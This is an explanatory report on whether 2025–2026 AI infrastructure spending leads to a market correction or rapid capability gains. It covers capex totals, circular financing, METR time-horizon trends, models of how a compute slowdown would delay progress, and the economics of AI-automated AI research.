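# Whether heavy AI investment ends in a financial correction or in rapid capability gains

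## The two outcomes and the size of the spending

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the largest objects of private investment in the world. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025. In spring 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to a *Financial Times* count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Some economists and investors expect AI to earn too little to justify the spending, which would lower share prices, cause losses for lenders and slow construction. Others, many of them inside the industry, expect the new computing power to produce far more capable AI systems within a few years. Both outcomes could happen, or neither, although the choice is commonly shortened to "bust or breakthrough". The outcome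 also matters for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and to measure and limit the harm they could do, because much of that research depends on the same companies and chips.

### Who pays whom

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets. The biggest spenders in AI are the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that run large cloud data centres. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are specialist firms that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell accelerators, which are processors that do many calculations in parallel.

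In the simplest case, the money starts with a customer, such as an insurance company that pays OpenAI to use a model. OpenAI pays a cloud provider for compute, the computing capacity used to train models, run experiments or run trained models for users (inference). The cloud provider buys servers from a maker such as Dell, Dell buys accelerators from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them. Nvidia keeps much of the money. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis for Goldman Sachs, puts its gross margin on data-centre processors at roughly 75%. Each firm books the payment it receives as revenue, so adding up every firm's "AI revenue" counts the same dollar several times.

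AI customers currently fund only part of the investment. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found from company filings that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash generated by all their operations, including advertising, shopping and ordinary software. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash; the others drew on reserves or raised money.

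The firms also own parts of each other. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), an article on the German investor site Aktiencheck, reports that Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and received $10 billion of revenue from it in the September quarter, roughly 11% of Microsoft's total. It puts the computing capacity that OpenAI has reserved with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others at about $750 billion. OpenAI's run rate, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. The commitments run over many years, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but they show how much the suppliers' plans depend on OpenAI's growth.

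In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to customers who use the money to buy its products. Nvidia has backed the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, both of which buy its chips. Such a deal can be sound if the neocloud finds customers who pay for its computing capacity. Until it does, the supplier's sales are partly its own money coming back, so outsiders cannot treat them as evidence of demand from people who use AI.

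### What the money buys

In the full version of Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026), Lee and Greenbaum estimate AI capex at $765 billion for 2026, with $494 billion for compute, $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. They inferred the total from analysts' forecasts for Nvidia, rather than from company budgets, by assuming that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on compute. They also assume that one Nvidia Rubin accelerator, including its share of the server, costs $80,500 and draws 3 kilowatts. At $15 million per megawatt, the data centre space for that accelerator adds about $45,000, and new generating capacity at $2,500 per kilowatt adds another $7,500, before any allowance for cooling overhead or the reuse of existing buildings.

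Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure had a similar split in the third quarter of 2026, with about 65% going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, according to management remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet gives servers a useful life of six years and data centres one of seven to 40. An asset's useful life is the number of years it is expected to earn money, and the accounts spread its cost over that period. A $50,000 chip with a useful life of five years therefore adds $10,000 a year to costs. If a better chip makes it uneconomic after three years, $20,000 of its cost remains with no income to cover it.

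In *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, Chen (2026) calculated that Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers equalled 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent in the June quarter, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Under Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions, the share would be closer to 48 cents. The most likely reasons for the gap are that the cloud operators also build things unrelated to AI and that some design their own chips.

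A larger budget also does not necessarily buy proportionately more compute. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to rising memory prices, according to Tom's Hardware. Data centres have also become more expensive. Lee and Greenbaum put the cost of a traditional cloud facility at roughly $10 million per megawatt and that of a next-generation AI facility at $15 million to $20 million.

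### Why the totals differ

Published spending totals for just four companies differ, even for past years. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) repeats the $410 billion figure for 2025, but the entries in the table below it add up to $360 billion. For 2024, Sharon Goldman (2026) gives just over $200 billion in *Fortune*'s *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, while Fitzgerald's percentages imply about $250 billion.

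Spending totals differ partly because some include lease payments. A company that rents a building or a rack of servers on a long contract may treat the deal as if it had bought the asset. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, while another Aktiencheck article, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), puts it at about $203 billion. Their figures for Meta differ by $1 billion, and the higher one matches the $34.91 billion that Meta (2026) reported "including principal payments on finance leases". Other obligations do not yet count as capex. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

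The companies also revise their plans during the year. In January 2026, Fitzgerald counted at least $640 billion in planned spending across the four companies. The total was $725 billion in the spring count, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Amazon and Alphabet both raised their plans after the spring count, but a lower figure for Microsoft offset most of the increase. In October, only Microsoft cut its plan, from $175 billion to $170 billion, which it blamed on outside suppliers delivering capacity late.

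Larger totals mostly come from counting more companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's lab xAI. The credit-rating agency Moody's adds Oracle and CoreWeave instead, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). The research firm TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Goldman Sachs, in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), tries to isolate AI investment wherever it takes place.

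| Whose spending | What counts | Total for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | All capex | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| The same four and SpaceX | All capex | Up to $828 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | All capex | Over $800 billion | Key4biz |
| The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | All capex | $957 billion | Telecompaper |
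| Companies worldwide | AI only | About $1 trillion | Goldman Sachs |
| The part of that world total spent in the US | AI only | $581 billion | Goldman Sachs |

To estimate AI spending, Goldman Sachs started with the analysts' consensus figure of $794 billion for spending by US hyperscalers. Its economists subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, because they think nearly all growth since then has gone to AI, and then added spending by private companies and firms abroad. They divided the total among countries based on where announced projects are located. By this estimate, the usual hyperscaler figure understates global AI spending by about $200 billion and overstates US AI spending by about the same amount.

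The bank's two cross-checks, one from company profits and the other from trade and national accounts, also came out near $1 trillion. Their agreement supports the estimated size of the increase since 2022, but it is weaker evidence that the whole increase is AI, because all three methods measure from the same base year. AI spending is hard to isolate. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and not all of that serves AI.

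Goldman Sachs estimates that $581 billion is about 1.8% of US GDP. By 18 November 2026 the bank had raised its estimate of global AI investment in 2026 to $1.1 trillion and was projecting $1.8 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The 2027 projection equals the bank's August estimate of all AI investment from 2022 to the end of 2026.

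### Falling prices, falling investment and bubbles

A correction is a fall in a share index of at least 10% from its recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Usage varies, and CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026) uses "correction" for a fall of 20%. A fall in investment is a drop in what companies spend on data centres and chips. A bubble exists when the income later earned from assets cannot justify their prices, or the investment in them, and buyers keep coming because they expect prices to rise further.

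Share prices can fall while investment grows. The Nasdaq had entered a correction by 6 November 2026, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Goldman Sachs's higher forecast came twelve days later. On 25 November, Dell's shares dropped 7.2% although the company had just raised its revenue and profit forecasts for the third time that year (Reuters, *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*).

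Investment can also fall without a crash. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and decline in fiscal 2029, when it plans to finance growth from its own cash, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. Shareholders might welcome this. In Bank of America's November survey, which PYMNTS cites, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

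Bubbles are harder to identify because the definition depends on income that nobody has earned yet. Prices can keep rising for years during a bubble, and higher interest rates or an unfavorable election result can bring down reasonable prices. Neither a 10% fall nor a recovery therefore shows whether prices were too high. Kenneth French, a finance professor at Dartmouth College, told CBS News that there is not enough information to judge whether current prices are too high or too low.

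### What counts as rapid progress

Capability has to be measured separately from prices and revenue. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Researchers also write benchmarks intended to be too hard for current systems, such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. A benchmark can no longer measure progress once models solve nearly all of it.

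A reasonable threshold for rapid gains is that the time horizon keeps doubling in months rather than years, as it has since 2024, and that the index and scores on newly written benchmarks rise with it. The most dramatic forecasts also include recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The time horizon, the index and benchmark scores could all rise quickly while total factor productivity, an economy's output per unit of labour and capital combined, barely grew.

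### Four combinations

Among those who expect losses, the research firm Capital Economics has made one of the most explicit forecasts. Its best guess is that an AI bubble will begin to burst in 2027. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argues instead that recent revenue growth justifies the spending. In their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described very fast progress in capability, with AI systems taking over AI research. The same year, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will unfold over decades.

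Heavy AI investment could lead to both a financial correction and rapid capability gains, so a person can expect both. James Reilly of Capital Economics told CBS News that the firm believes AI will be transformative and profitable, but less profitable than analysts expect.

| | Rapid capability gains | No rapid gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Correction** | Models improve quickly, but competition, including from open-weight models (whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run), pushes prices too low for investors to recover their money. | Models disappoint, customers stop raising their budgets, and share prices and orders for chips fall together. |
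| **No correction** | Better models bring in revenue fast enough to service the debts and pay for still more compute. | Companies find steady, profitable uses for models that improve slowly, and investors lower their hopes without a rush to sell. |

The rows and columns affect each other. Disappointing models would give investors a reason to sell, and a long funding shortage would leave the labs with less compute than planned. Neither effect is immediate, since installed chips keep working even if their owner's share price falls. By the 10% definition, the Nasdaq moved into the upper row in November 2026. The pace of AI development depends more on whether the fall in prices reduces spending on compute.

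## How spending turns into capability, and what a cut would delay

A fall in AI spending would slow technical progress only if it left researchers with less compute than they would otherwise have had. Labs use some of the compute they rent from cloud providers to serve customers. Some is training compute, used for the long runs that produce finished models, and the rest is experimental compute, used for shorter runs that test ideas for the next model.

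Researchers call it algorithmic progress when a new idea lets a lab reach the same performance with less compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as its "effective compute", the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If a lab doubles both, its effective compute rises fourfold.

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine *Bug*. The figure is approximate because the data for Nvidia and Google start in 2022, while those for other chip designers start only in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If both estimates are right, the largest training runs have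 been using a growing share of the world's chips or lasting longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

### How fast models have improved

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how AI models perform on more than a hundred software tasks. METR times skilled people on the tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

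The horizons in the table up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR, and the index values come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
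| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but it has grown faster recently. METR's January 2026 revision of the series put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

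The newest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the published series cannot be used to measure how much models have improved since the spring.

The Epoch index does not have that ceiling. It rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR tested. At that rate, 17 points equal 3.4 doublings, or one roughly every four months. This agrees with the recent METR trend, although the conversion is based on older METR results and may not hold for newer models.

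Good results on METR's tasks do not guarantee good results at work. METR scores the tasks automatically, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. Naam compared the horizons with records OpenAI and Google published of how their own staff use AI. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, models complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons inferred from the index were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

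Part of that gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. The trend is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving on tasks with clear answers than of how much work a company can hand them. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days of an employee's work.

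### Why the horizon might grow in step with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their argument starts from two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast algorithms improve when a lab has experimental compute E:

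growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive, so a lab that keeps its experimental compute constant improves its algorithms by a smaller percentage each year.

For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow equally fast. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, which gives:

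growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

The first equation also has a growth-rate version. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Then:

growth rate of Y = ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, substituting the result for A gives:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

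Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε has been constant too. The coefficient of g is then constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so if something quadruples every year, halving its growth rate means it doubles every year.

They estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With those values, doubling training compute alone would lengthen the horizon by 37%. Doubling the compute for experiments as well would lengthen it by about 85% in total, once the extra experiments had led to better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that gain would come from the training run.

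### The test on Llama and Qwen

Two quantities that both grow exponentially will always look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on time. They compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If ε is constant, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

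They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimated the horizon for most of these from scores on other benchmarks, but for Llama they ran METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single shared slope then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text. The ratio of data to model size therefore varied, and that ratio affects how efficiently a model uses its training compute. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same training loss (prediction error) at an ideal ratio, the R² rose to 0.949.

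A curve that allowed for diminishing returns fitted even better, at 0.972. The test therefore supports a strong relationship between training compute and the horizon, but leaves open whether the slope stays constant. It does not test the second equation, because nobody in the experiment used compute to invent new algorithms. That half of the argument rests on an analogy with research in other industries and on the history of a few labs.

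### The forecast

To apply the result, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of their doublings remain when compute growth slows. If returns to compute diminish, the delays become even longer. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability, for example, would arrive seven years late instead of two.

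OpenAI projected that it would keep expanding, with no crash, so the forecast mainly shows how much a gradual slowdown can matter when a trend depends on exponential growth.

### What a cut would delay from here

Suppose the best models have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the next milestone is a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, which takes 3.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, models would reach the milestone in about 14 months. If the growth rate of compute halved, each doubling would take eight months and models would reach the milestone in 27 months, a little over a year later.

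The time to reach the milestone also depends on the starting point. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can already complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. From 35 hours, the same milestone would be nine months away on the four-month trend and 18 months away with the slowdown.

The growth rate of compute can halve without spending halving, and even while companies buy more compute than they did the year before. Suppose the world starts a year with 100 units of AI computing capacity and buys 230 more, ending with 330, which matches the recent growth rate. To keep growing at that rate, it would have to buy 759 units the following year. If it bought only 270, capacity would reach 600 and the logarithmic growth rate would halve, even though purchases had risen by 17%. If purchases stayed at 230, growth would fall by more than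 half.

A plateau in chip orders would therefore be enough to produce the 27-month case, provided the labs' compute followed the world total. Growth could also slow without a crash. Goldman Sachs's projections imply that AI investment will grow about 64% in 2027. To keep capacity growing 3.3 times a year, companies would need roughly twice as much compute per dollar as in 2026. Pueyo (2026), in *The $100M Worker*, expects computers to improve by about 2.5 times a year, which would be enough, but that looks optimistic because memory and construction costs are rising.

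Any effect of a cut on capability would also take time to appear. Companies have already ordered many of the chips that will arrive over the next few quarters, and a lab needs months to turn new capacity into a finished model. An investor who sold in November 2026 because share prices were falling would not see any such effect until well into 2027.

### Whether compute is the bottleneck

The proportional result depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out recursive self-improvement in which algorithms keep improving quickly on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute it.

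They checked it by adding human researchers to the second equation, using estimates that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research. If OpenAI's staff kept growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, month-long tasks would be 25 months away rather than 27.

That modest difference depends on staff growing slowly compared with compute. If AI assistance instead made the labs' effective research labour grow tenfold a year, halving compute growth in the same equation would reduce horizon growth by only about 30%, and the milestone would arrive in about 19 months. A cut becomes less damaging if labour grows fast enough to provide a larger part of each year's progress, even if it doesn't replace compute.

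Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, which makes it hard to know how much progress depends on buying more compute. Pueyo cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of almost three times a year. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5 times a year from their own equations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. Other published estimates reach about 60 times a year.

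Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Some estimates cover only the initial training on large amounts of text, while others include the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the answer also depends on the size of the model, because many improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a new architecture saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient when the run is 100,000 times larger. Researchers who credit the whole fourfold gain to the architecture overlook the fact that it also depended on more compute.

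If much of algorithmic progress works this way, a freeze in compute would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. He has no internal company data to confirm this and asks the companies to publish theirs.

Epoch AI says that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model overall. A larger training run is therefore not necessary for every advance. But most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to another Epoch AI analysis that Whitfill and colleagues cite, and they assume in one of their checks that training takes only a tenth of the total. Total research compute could still be the constraint on progress, because OpenAI could have found the improvements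 in GPT-5 by using more compute for experiments and less for the final run.

Marcus gives a different reason to doubt the link in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He attributes much of the recent improvement to tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to larger models. These tools need little training compute, so if he is right, labs could keep improving them during a compute shortage, though they would still have to run many tests to find out which ones helped.

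Chinese companies are another apparent exception. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* reports that they were expected to invest less than a tenth as much in data centres in 2026 as American companies. Yet K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, performed about 95% as well as Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5 on widely used benchmarks and cost 70% less to use. Lower construction costs and efficient engineering explain part of this. The article also mentions accusations that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation.

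A company that learns from a leader's published methods and outputs can catch up with much less compute than the leader used, but that does not show how much compute the next advance would require. A US spending cut would probably narrow the gap at first, because the leading companies would advance more slowly and state-funded builders in China might keep expanding. It could slow the followers later, when they had fewer new American models to learn from.

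### What the chips already installed would allow

After a crash, owners would keep running their installed chips as long as customers paid more than the running cost, because they have already paid for the chips. If a neocloud went bankrupt, its creditors would have the same incentive to keep renting out its chips. Labs with cash might even pay less for compute, but a lab that could no longer pay its bills would lose access to it.

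A lab could also move chips from customers to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical lab that uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities. Moving the remaining 34% to research would increase the lab's research compute by half, as much as about four months of growth at a rate of 3.3 times a year. The lab could do this only once, and it would give up the revenue that pays for its compute. During a funding shortage, it would be more likely to move chips from research to customers.

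The equations imply that with no new research compute, progress would continue but slow quickly. If β is 1, a convenient value for illustration, algorithmic efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. Starting from the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, it would reach 2.3 times its original level after one year and 3.5 times after two. A 16-hour horizon would grow to about 28 hours in those two years, compared with about 170 hours on the old seven-month trend.

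This calculation leaves out any help AI systems give to research, which is the main reason progress could be faster. It also assumes that research compute stops growing entirely, which few forecasts of a correction include. After an ordinary slump, chips already on order would keep arriving for a while and some firms would keep buying. Capability would then be between the trend and the path with frozen compute, and closer to the trend in the first year.

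### How the forecast has fared since 2025

AI capability has grown faster than the baseline Whitfill and colleagues used to measure delays. GPT-5 had a time horizon of three hours in August 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, models would have reached 16 hours in January 2027. By May 2026, about eight months earlier, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

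If the horizon kept doubling every four months from there, models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027. The forecast date of 2033 now looks much too late unless progress slows sharply before then. OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute, due in about 2028, would come too late to delay this milestone, but it could still delay harder ones, such as tasks that take a person a year.

The faster trend is also harder to fit to the equations. With ε at 0.454, a seven-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute growing about fourfold and algorithms improving 3.5-fold would account for that. A four-month doubling time requires almost 100-fold growth a year. If training compute still grows four- to fivefold, algorithms must be improving 20- to 24-fold a year, far above the researchers' central estimate but within their confidence interval.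 Alternatively, ε may be higher for current models than for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, or the recent horizons may overstate the improvement.

In November 2026, METR reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which leaves algorithms as the explanation in the equations. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance with research, which would weaken the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experimental compute as its researchers became more productive.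 Allowing for this expansion, he says, lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. If so, a cut in compute would still slow progress considerably.

Nobody has observed the effect of a slowdown yet, because compute has kept growing since the forecast appeared. Better data on how labs divide their compute would help to distinguish between the explanations before a slowdown happens. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among its proposed public measures. For now, a reasonable estimate is that halving compute growth would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by about a year. A shorter delay is more likely if AI systems are already doing much of the research.

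## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest argument for rapid gains is that the investment pays for AI systems that can do AI research. A lab could run thousands of copies of such a system to build a better one, then use that one to build its successor. If each system speeds up research enough, capability could keep accelerating on the chips already installed, even after investors stopped paying for more.

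People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI tools that help a programmer to systems that build their successors alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term in their models and ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. Fast progress alone does not show this, because the labs' staff and chips have each been growing two- to threefold a year or more, which would produce rapid gains without any feedback. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough people work in parallel and share their results.

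### The acceleration condition

The economist Charles Jones proposed a general law of research in 1995. The equation for experimental compute in the previous section is a version of it. If A is the efficiency of AI software and L is research labour, then:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ ÷ A^β

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones assumed λ was at most 1 because people duplicate each other's work. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, firms have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

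AI could supply those researchers. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, a lab that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, L is therefore proportional to A, and the law becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the same test as whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

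Small differences in β lead to very different outcomes. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the doubling time from software improvements alone.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Time for ten doublings | 26 months | 91 months |
| Pace of progress after ten doublings | Four times the initial pace | A quarter of the initial pace |
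| Time for endless doublings | 35 months | No limit |

With β at 0.8, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under three years. With β at 1.2, efficiency still grows a thousandfold in seven and a half years, but the tenth doubling alone takes almost 16 months.

Both cases start from today's pace, but a lab that had automated all its research might start much faster because its workforce would be much larger. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on work that takes a human researcher a day, so OpenAI could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could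 be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has measured r for a fully automated lab. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

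The data are also compatible with a slowdown. In two of the three areas, the 90% credible interval for r extends below 1, and in one it reaches 0.38. The average λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although duplicated work should make the gain smaller. One likely reason is that compute grew alongside the research workforce, so the estimates include some gains that came from chips rather than people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if compute stopped growing.

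The estimates could also understate the acceleration. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and one much more capable AI researcher might achieve more than any number of mediocre ones. The central estimates suggest that progress would accelerate after full automation, but they are too uncertain to support a precise schedule.

### How quickly the loop could run

If doubling times keep shrinking by the same proportion, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real system can do that, so Ord looks at what would interrupt the curve, focusing on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. In the equation, every improvement feeds back instantly, but a lab has to build a better model, test it and put it to work before that model can help with the next one.

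If each cycle takes at least a month, a lab can complete at most 12 a year. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so capability remains finite at every date, however large the improvements become. A singularity is possible only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. For example, if the first cycle took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all be over within four years.

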